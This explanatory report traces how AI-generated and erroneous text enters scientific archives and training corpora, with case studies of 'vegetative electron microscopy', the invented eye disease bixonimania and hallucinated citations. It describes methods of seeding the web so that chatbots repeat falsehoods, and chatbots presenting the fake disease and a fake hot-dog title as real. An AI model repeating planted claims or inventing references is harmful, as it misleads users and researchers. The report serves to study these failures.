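# How AI-generated material contaminates the historical and scientific record, and what it does to later AI training

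## How documents become training data and what counts as contamination

The historical and scientific record is the documents, images, data and citations that people later consult as evidence of what happened or what researchers found. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI models have produced a growing share of what is added to it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Much AI-generated material is unlabeled, and some of it is false. Journals publish it, archives and citation databases store it, and developers collect it from the web to train new models. False material made up by one model can therefore reach historians and the training data of later models as if a person had vouched for it.

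Here, a generated artifact is any text, image, data set or metadata entry that an AI model produced wholly or mainly. A training corpus is the text or images a model learns from.

### From a web page to a training corpus

A research article on a journal's website might have a publication date, a byline, and a disclosure by the authors that a chatbot wrote part of the text. The journal might later add a banner announcing a correction. These details make up most of the article's provenance (its documented origin and the history of who held or changed it), but hardly any of them appear in the article's prose. They are in the page header, in a sidebar, in hidden fields in the code or, for many corrections, on a different page.

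Repositories, aggregators and search indexes soon copy the article. A copy made before the correction has no banner, and nobody is obliged to add one. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) shows how such copies can end up in training data. RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, excluded every page on wikipedia.org, but a model trained on it could still predict Wikipedia text because other sites had copied it. The model did best on versions of the articles from around January 2020, although the corpus ran to February 2023.

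Most open models, and many closed ones, rely on the crawler run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away an archive of web pages. By November 2025 the archive held over 300 billion pages from more than 100 crawls, each covering roughly three billion pages (Common Crawl, 2025). Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, explained in a 2023 forum thread, *Mixture of questions*, that the crawler finds addresses through links and site maps, and that a site's rank in the web's network of links determines how many of its pages are sampled. A well-connected publisher therefore contributes more pages than an obscure local archive. The archive is not a representative sample of the web, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) points out, and Common Crawl deliberately leaves it uncurated so that users can do their own filtering.

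This step preserves almost all of the article, since Common Crawl stores the raw page and cuts off only very long files. But the archive is append-only, so if the crawler captured the page before the correction, the uncorrected version stays there permanently, alongside any later capture. Common Crawl also dates each page by when it was captured, and Cheng and colleagues found a fair amount of old text in new crawls. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that the true date of a web text is often impossible to obtain. It instead uses the date the Internet Archive first indexed each address, which was available for only about 65% of them.

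Next, a program extracts the readable text from the page's code and discards the rest. The publication date is often lost permanently at this step. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse, a common extraction program, does not reliably recover the date, so the project had to run a second program to get it. The byline and the disclosure about the chatbot stay if they are in the body of the article, but are probably lost if they are in a sidebar or a hidden field. Some builders remove provenance deliberately. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes removing ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes from scanned books, because these modern additions would leak later knowledge into a model trained on historical texts and meant to have none.

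The Allen Institute for AI used Resiliparse for Olmo 3 and published the model's full recipe. The counts below for the remaining steps come from *Olmo 3* (2025) and cover 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024.

| Step | Documents left | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | Page code and much of the layout |
| Rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, odd symbols, internal repetition, text not in English |
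| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | All but one of each set of identical texts |
| Merging of near-copies | 9.8 billion | Versions that differ only slightly |
| Cutting of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Boilerplate inside the remaining pages |

*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that the language filter for another open corpus kept only about 40% of Common Crawl documents, those identified as English.

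Merging near-copies matters most to whether a correction survives. Near-copies are typically the same text on several sites with different headers or footers, and a correction banner is a difference of about that size. The Olmo 3 team kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster, so the banner may survive if the crawler visited the journal last, but not if it visited an uncorrected mirror last. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a similar preference in an earlier corpus, where removal ran from the newest crawl back to the oldest. The last step in the table is more likely to remove labels. It deletes passages of 500 bytes or more (about 80 words) that recur across the corpus, keeping at least one copy, and also deletes short fragments between two such passages. A publisher's standard disclosure paragraph or retraction notice, the formal statement that a paper should no longer be relied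 on, fits that description well.

Cheng and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which several versions of the same page often survive duplicate removal because their wording differs too much for the program to match them. A corpus can thus contain both the corrected and the uncorrected article, with no indication of which came later.

Finally, the Olmo 3 team scored each remaining page for quality with a classifier, a small program that learns from examples, then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Common Crawl pages made up 76.1% of the resulting mix. The classifier's examples of good text came largely from collections of chatbot conversations, which may bias the scores towards chatbot-style writing. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They ran a closely related classifier on machine-generated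 text that contained deliberate mistakes, and 42.6% of it scored high enough to be kept, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

Models are usually trained on plain text without its source address or country of origin, even where the corpus still stores them. Developers could include this information, and Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested the effect of doing so in *MAPLE*. They trained pairs of models on identical news articles, one with the source address, country and continent written above each article and one without. They then asked both models each question about two countries with different right answers, naming the country each time. In the larger pair, the model trained with labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of cases, against 21.4% for the model trained without them, a modest gain. The experiment shows that a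 model can learn from provenance labels, but it concerned geography, so it doesn't establish whether a model would make equally good use of a label such as "corrected" or "written by AI".

### What counts as contamination

From here on, "contamination" means the entry of AI-generated material into a record or corpus without a reliable label or check, so that it passes for human evidence. This applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and whether or not the material is accurate. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for test questions that leak into training data, which is a separate problem.

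Contamination, unlike forgery and data poisoning, can happen without any intent to deceive. A forger means to deceive whoever consults the record, with or without AI. Data poisoning targets the model, and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the deliberate addition of misleading information to training material so that a chatbot later repeats it. Contamination can occur simply because a student pastes in a chatbot's paragraph and an editor misses it. Ordinary error, such as a clerk miscopying a date, is also innocent, but its source is human, and historians have long experience with such mistakes. The categories can overlap, since a forger who uses an image generator both commits forgery and contaminates the archive.

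The filters don't separate any of these. Zhang and colleagues put the deliberately faulty computer code through a public filtering sequence, and 93.6% of it survived, nearly the rate for genuine code (95.0%). About two thirds of the samples they checked by hand contained real defects, and filtering barely changed that share. The filters score a document's form, so a fluent falsehood has the same advantage whether it got onto the web by accident or somebody planted it.

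AI-generated material can be true. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines long, too many for a person to read in a reasonable time, but nobody had to because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The next day the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on four grounds: experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis; dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result; two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly that statement; and several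 separately written checking programs had accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and also found no errors.

The certificate does not mention Claude, but the omission does no harm because none of the four checks depends on who or what wrote the proof. A check this strong can substitute for a label. Rubinstein's page also includes a document that is labeled but not fully proved, a 265-page guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The guide rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Because the page discloses this and calls the guide a working draft, the guide does not count as contamination.

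The same reasoning covers synthetic data, which is generated material used for training. In a later training stage, the Olmo 3 team used a mix of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), more than half from collections the team marked as synthetic. Whether that is good for the model is an open question, but the team knew the material was not human writing.

### Two harms

Contamination does damage in two ways that are easily confused. The more obvious is that false items enter the record, such as a reference to a paper nobody wrote or a photograph of an event that never took place. Each can be caught individually by comparing it with the ground truth, meaning the facts or genuine examples used to check a claim or a model.

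The other harm is a loss of variety, which can happen even when every sentence is true. In an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, a language model asked when the school year starts tends to answer September, which is right in the United States but wrong in Australia, India and Japan. The model has probably seen the other answers, but it tends to give the most common one. If thousands of people publish such answers, September becomes more common on the web, and a model trained on the new web sees the other dates less often and gives them less often. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the severe form of this, which follows repeated rounds of training on model output.

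Fact-checkers cannot detect the second process, the loss of variety, because there is no false document to find. Researchers can find it only by comparing a whole collection with an earlier or genuine one and counting what has become rare. The two problems need different remedies, because deleting false papers does not restore variety, and a varied corpus can still be full of fabrications.

### Training and retrieval

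A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a document because the model learned it in training or because the chatbot fetched the document from the web while answering, which engineers call retrieval. A retrieved falsehood goes away when the page is taken down or the search engine stops returning it, but a learned one stays until the developer retrains the model or finds another way to correct it.

Timing is the simplest evidence that a chatbot got a claim through retrieval, because training is too slow to pick up a new page within a day. The web data for Olmo 3 stopped at the end of 2024 and the report on the model appeared in December 2025, so training takes in a new page only after months at best. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put up a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours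 Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, he wrote in an article that the Namibian Sun reprinted as *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*. Claude did not repeat it.

The source of an older claim is harder to identify. If the answer links to the false page, the model probably retrieved it. If the claim persists with web search switched off, the model has most likely learned it in training, though it may also have guessed from the wording of the question. If the training corpus is public, anyone can search it for the claim. Cheng and colleagues developed a method for text that exists in dated versions. They took monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well a model predicted each version. The version it predicts best is closest to the text it was trained on.

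Alyukov and colleagues tried to work out from the pattern of chatbots' answers whether material from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, reached them through training or through search. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and had suggested that the network was seeding the web to influence AI models. The researchers reasoned that if this had worked through training, references to the network should appear across all kinds of questions. If chatbots were merely searching topics that reliable outlets ignore, references should cluster around obscure questions. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in two countries, four times each, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network, almost always in reply to the narrowest prompts.

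That favours retrieval, but not decisively. The numbers are small, and nearly all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. A claim learned in training would also surface mainly under narrow questions if only a few pages mentioned it. The study's *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that all the chatbots had web search and decided when to use it, so a given answer could have come from either retrieval or training.

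Both routes lead back to where they began, because people publish what chatbots tell them:

Record → crawl → training corpus → model → new documents → record

Record → search → chatbot's answer → new documents → record

The training loop takes about a year, but the retrieval loop can take as little as a day. Suppose a reader had put one of those hot-dog answers into a blog post. The next crawl would find the same claim on two pages, Germain's and the blogger's. Duplicate removal would probably keep both because the chatbot had reworded the claim, and the next corpus would contain what looked like two independent sources for a championship that never took place.

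## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a scanning error that models learned

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have got into scientific papers by accident, unlike Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship, which he made up on purpose. It began with ordinary mistakes rather than with an AI model. The phrase sounds like a laboratory technique, but no such technique exists. Scanning electron microscopy, which does exist, sweeps a beam of electrons across a specimen to make an image of its surface. In bacteriology, "vegetative" describes a cell that is growing and dividing, as opposed to a dormant spore.

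### Where the phrase came from

Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who investigates suspect papers, proposed that the phrase came from a two-column article published in 1959. "Vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that converts scanned pages to text would join them if it missed the gap between the columns and read straight across. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers withdrawn and fraudulent research, reported the idea as speculation and added that a Google search for the phrase returns the 1959 article. That would make sense if Google's copy of the text had merged the columns, but a search engine can also return a page because the words appear separately on it.

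In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, an article for The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) of the Queensland University of Technology traced the merged columns to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The evidence for the scanning error is good, since anyone can look at the pages and see how the words line up. The link between that error and modern papers is much weaker. A chemist writing about wastewater has little reason to read a 1950s article on bacteria, let alone copy a garbled line from it. Magazinov suggested that a language model had picked up the phrase and that a group of authors had then copied the model's text from paper to paper.

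Readers commenting on Reddit and under the Retraction Watch report suggested a simpler explanation based on the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative", which differ by a single dot. A person or translation program that misread the dot would turn the name of a real technique into a meaningless phrase. Snoswell and colleagues accepted this as the probable source of the earliest uses they found, which were in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019.

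Several details support the explanation that the phrase came from a translation error. Most of the papers in which Magazinov found it have authors from Iran, which a scanning fault in an American journal cannot explain. The authors also seem to have meant "scanning". When the publisher MDPI corrected one of the papers, it replaced the phrase with "scanning electron microscopy", and another paper's abstract lists "SEM-mapping" among its methods, using the usual abbreviation for that technique. One reader found the phrase in a 2020 paper on an Iranian journal's site, in the abstract on the web page but not in the PDF, which suggests that somebody prepared the English for the web separately. This evidence is circumstantial, and Snoswell and colleagues say only that the early uses appear to come from a translation error, but that still explains the papers better than the 1959 scan does. The scan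 matters more to how the phrase got into language models.

### How publishers answered

A Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed the phrase in November 2022 and commented on PubPeer, a forum where scientists criticise published work. Magazinov heard about it from the chemist, searched Google Scholar and found several more examples. By February 2025 a similar search returned nearly two dozen articles, counting the variant "vegetative electron microscope". Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers that April.

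The phrase is now one of the fingerprints in the Problematic Paper Screener, a tool that checks the scientific literature for signs of fraud. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, describes how the tool finds odd wording by searching a database of about 130 million articles for more than 7,000 suspect expressions. Many of these are "tortured phrases", such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence", which authors or their software produce by swapping in synonyms to get past plagiarism checks. "Vegetative electron microscopy" probably has a different history, but the tool detects it in the same way.

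The paper that the Russian chemist had spotted was *Photodegradation of ibuprofen laden-wastewater using sea-mud catalyst/H2O2 system* (2022), in a Springer Nature journal. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024 along with other articles, citing concerns including compromised peer review, irrelevant references and "nonstandard phrases". Nicholas Wise, who investigates research fraud at Cambridge, had matched the paper to a 2022 Telegram advertisement, in Farsi, that offered places on its author list. The abstract is also inconsistent, listing catalyst doses of up to 3 grams per litre among the conditions tested but reporting that the process worked best at 5.

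MDPI's correction, to a different paper, also removed irrelevant citations and changed "extracellular cells" to "extracellular membrane".

Elsevier at first defended the phrase when it appeared in *Agricultural wastes*, a 2023 review article by Saberi-Riseh, Gholizadeh Vazvani and colleagues, whose senior author was also an editor at the journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief was content with the wording because it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". That explanation is wrong, as Magazinov objected, because the article used the phrase about cellulose that bacteria made from date syrup, which is not a vegetative structure. Elsevier later issued a correction, according to Snoswell and colleagues. As of May 2026, the article's record in the repository of Scotland's Rural College, the senior author's institution, did not mention the correction,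 and readers had downloaded 860 copies from there.

### Dating the error by testing older models

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving models of different ages snippets of the 1950s papers and looking at how each model continued the text. A language model estimates how probable each possible next word is, so a model trained on many examples of a wrong continuation will rank it above the sensible ones. If older models continue a snippet sensibly and newer ones don't, the error probably entered the training data sometime in between.

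| Model | Released | Training data its developer disclosed | Continued with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 2018 | Books and Wikipedia | No |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | Web pages linked from Reddit | No |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, books, Wikipedia | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 2023 version | No full list | Yes |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2024 | No full list | Yes |
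| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | 2024 | No full list | Yes |

The team gives a figure only for GPT-3.5, in which the nonsense phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next-best continuation. The model clearly favored the phrase but still had a fair chance of giving a sensible answer.

The team then compared what was known about each model's training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely source. GPT-3 was the first of these models to use it. Kevin Witzenberger, a member of the team, told Freethink for *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that the change between models let them date the error. Freethink noted that the team could make the comparison only because OpenAI had listed GPT-3's sources. Nobody could do the same for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5.

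This reasoning by elimination leaves other explanations open. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and its training data included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI never described. Larger models memorise rare strings more readily, so the phrase might have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 memorising it. The BERT result is weaker evidence still, because BERT fills in missing words and was not built to continue a text. The direct check would be to search GPT-3's own selection of Common Crawl for the merged line, but OpenAI has not released that selection. The full archive runs to millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large technology companies can search.

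Even if the phrase came through Common Crawl, the test doesn't show which pages it was on. By 2020 the web held machine-read copies of the 1950s papers and English abstracts of the Iranian ones. The snippets came from the 1950s papers, and a model that continues a passage about bacteria with this phrase has quite possibly memorised the garbled scan. But a model that had met the phrase only in Iranian abstracts might do the same after the word "vegetative". It would help to give the models a methods section about nanoparticles or wastewater and see whether they named the same technique. A model would be unlikely to use the phrase there unless it had learned it from papers of that kind.

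Like the Problematic Paper Screener, the method works only on errors that somebody already knows about. Magazinov and the Russian chemist had to find the phrase by eye before anyone could test a model for it.

### Is the error permanent?

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. They give good reasons why removal is hard. Deleting every document that contains the phrase would also delete their own article, the Retraction Watch report and every other page explaining that the phrase is nonsense. A model trained on the remaining documents would be less likely to produce the phrase, but it would also be unable to explain the error to a user who asked about it.

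Correcting the phrase instead of deleting it is difficult because the error has two origins. In an Iranian paper, the right correction is probably to change "vegetative" to "scanning". In the 1959 article, that change would add a second error, because the original sentence was about vegetative cells. The only proper correction there is to read the page again with the columns separated. A program would have to distinguish between the two kinds of document. General quality filters are unlikely to help, since the phrase is grammatical and sounds technical.

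The evidence on whether the error is permanent in models, rather than in the corpus, is thinner and older. The team wrote in April 2025 that the phrase "may now be permanently embedded", based on tests that ended with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Those tests show that the error lasted about four years, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, through several rounds of training. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published a test of any later model, so it is unknown whether current models still produce the phrase.

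The error may well have faded. Since February 2025 many web pages have discussed the phrase, nearly all of them calling it meaningless, and models trained since then have probably seen some of them. Because the phrase had appeared in only about two dozen papers, the corrections might now outnumber the errors. A model that has memorised the 1959 article might still complete its exact lines with the phrase, yet answer correctly when a user asks what vegetative electron microscopy is. The Queensland team ran only the completion test. To show that the error still misleads anyone, a researcher would also have to ask current models what the phrase means and check whether they use it unprompted when drafting a methods section.

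### What the models carried, and to whom

The faulty scan and the mistranslated abstracts are ordinary errors, not contamination as this report uses the term, because no generative model seems to have produced them. Contamination would begin when a model wrote the phrase into a new paper and nobody caught it. Snoswell and colleagues show that models could have done this, since GPT-3 and its successors had learned the phrase and produced it in place of sensible wording in at least one setting. Models from two rival companies produced the same nonsense, which suggests that a flaw in widely shared web data can reach several developers at once. Before models learned the phrase, hardly anyone except people reading about bacteria would have come across the merged line in a scanned 1950s paper.

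It is unclear whether any of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model. The papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3. The ibuprofen paper went online on 3 October 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though authors could already use GPT-3 and other rewriting programs. Snoswell and colleagues report that the phrase became more common in the 2020s. The spread of language models could explain this, but so could authors copying from one another, or a business that sells papers reusing its own text. With only 22 papers, a single busy group could account for most of the rise.

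The authors' countries are weak evidence against models as the main route. People all over the world use chatbots to write papers, so if models were spreading the phrase, it should appear in papers from many countries. Most of the papers Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which fits the translation error. The Elsevier review, which went online about a year after ChatGPT's release, also has authors based there. But Magazinov searched after hearing of the chemist's find in November 2022, and if he did so soon afterwards, hardly any of the papers he found could have been written with ChatGPT. Papers published after 2020 with no Iranian author would be more telling, because a misread Farsi dot is unlikely to explain them.

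## Bixonimania: an invented disease that chatbots described as real

In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, began posting online about bixonimania, an eye disease she had made up. It supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light from screens. Because she also invented the word, every use of it must come, directly or indirectly, from her team. That makes this case easier to trace than "vegetative electron microscopy", which had at least two separate origins.

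### How the team planted the disease

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea from her teaching. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* (2026), that few of her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, understood how developers build language models. She wanted an example they could follow from a loose mention on the web to a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers. She knew that many models learn from Common Crawl and reasoned that a university and a named researcher would carry more weight there than a company, so she invented both. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* (2026), the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists share work before peer review.

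Both preprints appeared on Preprints.org, a server that MDPI supports. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April 2024, describes a program that recognises the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reports a randomised trial in which volunteers spent up to twelve hours a day under a blue lamp for four weeks, and the pigment around their eyes became 15% more intense. The lead author on both is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". His university and its city do not exist.

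The team left plenty of other clues. The first preprint follows its 92% figure with the remark that this is impressive because "this entire paper is made up". One reference is labelled "Fictional Reference". The acknowledgements thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and funding is credited to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The second preprint has "fifty made-up individuals" in its exposure group and an "r-BS design" in its title.

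Some clues take a little expertise to spot. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eyelid conditions. The second preprint sorts its volunteers into Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the scale runs from I to VI. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red.

The hoax was obvious to anyone who read the full papers, but nearly all the jokes are in the body text. The first preprint's abstract, which Preprints.org also showed on a separate page, does not indicate that anything is invented. The main giveaway in the second abstract is the pair of impossible skin types. Search engines and citation databases often show only the abstract, and a person or program that stopped there would have seen a dull but ordinary study.

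### What the chatbots answered

The first chatbot answers describing bixonimania as real date from April 2024. Chris Stokel-Walker collected the answers for a Nature report published on 7 April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine repeats three of them. Microsoft's Copilot replied that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini answered that "Bixonimania is a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light". ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

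A question that names the disease is a weak test, because chatbots tend to go along with whatever the user assumes. The "indeed" in Copilot's answer suggests that it was agreeing with something in the question. Gemini's answer is stronger evidence because it gave blue light as the cause, which the word "bixonimania" doesn't suggest. Unless the question mentioned blue light, Gemini can only have got that detail from something the team had written.

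The better test is to describe the symptoms without naming the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she did this, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. Only after she had ruled those out did it ask whether she had been spending time in front of a screen. She said yes, and added that she was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbot then suggested several other conditions, including ordinary hyperpigmentation, and finally bixonimania. It is somewhat reassuring that the invented disease came last, but a worried person who spends all day at a computer might easily give the same replies.

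It is hard to say how common such answers were, because the quoted replies are single examples, with no count of how many times anyone asked or how often a chatbot replied that it knew of no such disease. It is clearer that the answers changed over time. In May 2026 Scientific American's presenter described the false diagnosis as something users might have received the year before. After Nature's report appeared, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

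### Did the models learn it or look it up?

According to Osmanovic Thunström, the models learned about the disease in training, after Common Crawl collected the posts and preprints and the developers' filters failed to remove them. She had expected a filter to catch the preprints and was surprised that none did.

The dates don't support this for the answers of April 2024. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so any chatbot that described the disease that month did so before the preprint existed or within five days of its posting. The blog posts were at most a few weeks old, too recent to have been used in training. The chatbots must have found the team's pages through live search or relied on the wording of the question. Osmanovic Thunström also recalls noticing "immediately" that the systems had picked up the blogs, which points to search, as with Thomas Germain's hot-dog page.

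If so, the early answers can't show how developers filter their training data, because the documents had not yet been through a filter. She may still be right about the filters, since they score a document's form and not its truth, but the evidence for that comes from other studies.

It is harder to tell whether answers from 2025 came from training data or a web search. By then, companies could have released models trained on pages from spring 2024, and both preprints were still online for crawlers to copy. The chatbots could also search the web, though Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web. So why don't they?* describes them as inconsistent about when they do.

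Because the date of the invention is known, researchers could test whether bixonimania entered training data by comparing older and newer models, as the Queensland team did for "vegetative electron microscopy". With web search off, they could describe the symptoms, without the name, to a model trained before March 2024 and to a later one. Osmanovic Thunström doesn't mention such a test in her interview. The corrected answers of 2026 don't settle the question either, because they may come from web searches that now find articles about the hoax, from newer training data, or from a company fixing a well-publicised embarrassment by hand.

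### Into a journal and out again

Bixonimania entered the peer-reviewed literature on 27 November 2024, when Cureus, a Springer Nature medical journal, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) had studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM), at a teaching hospital in the Indian state of Haryana. In the discussion they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". They added that research on the mechanism was under way, and cited the second preprint.

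Banchhor and colleagues had found that patients with severe dark circles spent more time in front of screens than patients with mild ones, an average of 6.6 hours compared with 3.1. The sentence supported their argument because the invented trial seemed to explain this association.

It is unknown how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, takes the citation as a sign that some researchers use AI to find references and never read the papers. That may have happened here, but the reference has the right title, authors and address, and an ordinary search for eyelid pigmentation and blue light could have turned it up. Everything in the Cureus sentence is also in the preprint's abstract, which describes the condition as "recently identified", attributes it to blue light and recommends more research on the mechanism. They could have written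 the sentence after reading only the abstract, with or without a chatbot. They probably did not read the methods section, which describes the volunteers as "very made-up".

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots more confident about the disease because it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. This is plausible for a chatbot that searches the web, since it would now find a clinical study alongside the preprints. But she doesn't compare answers from before and after November 2024, so this remains a guess.

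Cureus withdrew the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it and after Nature had contacted the journal. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and adds that the editors no longer trust the accuracy or provenance of the work. The authors disagreed. Their objection is partly reasonable, because the measurements on 250 patients do not depend on one sentence in the discussion. The editors' view is also reasonable, since authors who cite a source without reading it may have been careless elsewhere. The notice does not name bixonimania or identify the three references.

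On 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's report, Preprints.org took down the first preprint and replaced the text of the second with a withdrawal notice that gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. The second had been online for 23 months, and any copy that Common Crawl made in that time stays in its archive without the notice.

### The ethics of planting a false disease

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team consulted physicians, patients and anyone else who could help to make the project as harmless as possible. Her main defence is that other people could use the same method for malicious purposes, in academia or outside it, and that the public should know how easily it works. The project also produced evidence that a warning about authors citing papers they haven't read could not have provided, because a medical journal cited the project's invented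 author, the Lying Loser.

In *Preprints in the Age of AI*, posted on 15 April 2026, the server's editors warned that submitting fabricated material, by hand or with AI, could undermine trust in scientific communication and strain systems built for open exchange. They also put much of the blame on AI systems that treat a preprint like a reviewed article. Both points are fair, but their own screening had let through two papers with openly invented participants. The server had also dealt with fabricated material before. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) reports that its staff had removed a preprint with invented references and blacklisted its authors. In that case a real scientist, Henrik Enghoff, complained after an automatic alert told him that the preprint cited his work. Bixonimania's supposed experts were fictional, so nobody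 received an alert, and blacklisting doesn't work against authors who don't exist. The editors say that since 2024 they have checked authors in more detail, adopted policies on disclosing AI use and involved the advisory board more in screening.

The medical advice in the preprints raises a more serious objection. The first preprint states that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light, and that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis. Conjunctivitis is real and often contagious, and some forms need prompt treatment. Someone with an infected eye who believed a chatbot's summary of that passage might buy glasses and wait. The interview suggests that chatbots named conjunctivitis first, which lowers the risk, but the team could not have known they would when it posted the text. A disease with no treatment advice would have tested the chatbots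 just as well.

Only one reference in the first preprint is labeled "Fictional Reference." The second preprint lists three articles about bixonimania, two of them dated 2023, and credits them to real dermatology journals without a warning. Those articles cannot be genuine, since the word did not yet exist in 2023, but a program that harvests citations has no way to detect this.

On 9 April 2026, the day before the withdrawal, Reuther asked whether the fake preprints should stay online. The chatbots had given the team its main result within weeks, but the preprints stayed up for almost two years. Leaving them online made the Cureus citation possible, which was the project's most striking finding. But because of that citation, Banchhor and colleagues lost a paper that recorded the cases of 250 real patients. They had a duty to read what they cited, but they never agreed to be part of an experiment.

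On April Fool's Day 2006 the BMJ published a gentler medical hoax as part of a campaign against companies that promote illnesses to sell treatments. It described "motivational deficiency disorder", a supposed form of extreme laziness. Human readers could tell from the date that it was a joke. Text extraction often loses the date, so a hoax meant for machines needs its warning in the title and the first line of the abstract. Such a warning might have spoiled the test for people, though it would have made the test harder for chatbots. Germain's hot-dog page suggests another compromise, a falsehood that would not lead anyone to seek medical help. His test could not have shown whether a journal would cite a false paper. The team needed a scholarly server for that, but it could have told the server's editors in advance and agreed on a date for taking the papers down.

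## Citations to papers that do not exist

The second bixonimania preprint cited three dermatology articles that Osmanovic Thunström's team had made up. Language models also make up references, by accident, and thousands of authors have published them. Researchers call these hallucinated citations. They are usually formatted perfectly and often name real scientists as authors.

Citations to papers that do not exist are among the easiest forms of contamination to measure. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists by searching for its title in library and publisher indexes, whereas judging most other sentences in a scientific paper requires knowing the subject and weighing the evidence. The indexes have gaps, especially for newspapers, reports and journals in languages other than English, so a failed search is strong evidence of a fake but not proof.

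### How a model invents a reference

A language model writes by picking probable next words. Its training data contains so many references that it learns their form thoroughly: surnames, a year, a title made of the field's usual terms, a journal, a volume and page numbers. But the details of a particular real reference may appear together in only a handful of documents. If the model hasn't memorised them, it can still complete the pattern with a surname that often appears near the topic and a title that such a person might well have written, and nothing in the process checks that the pieces belong together.

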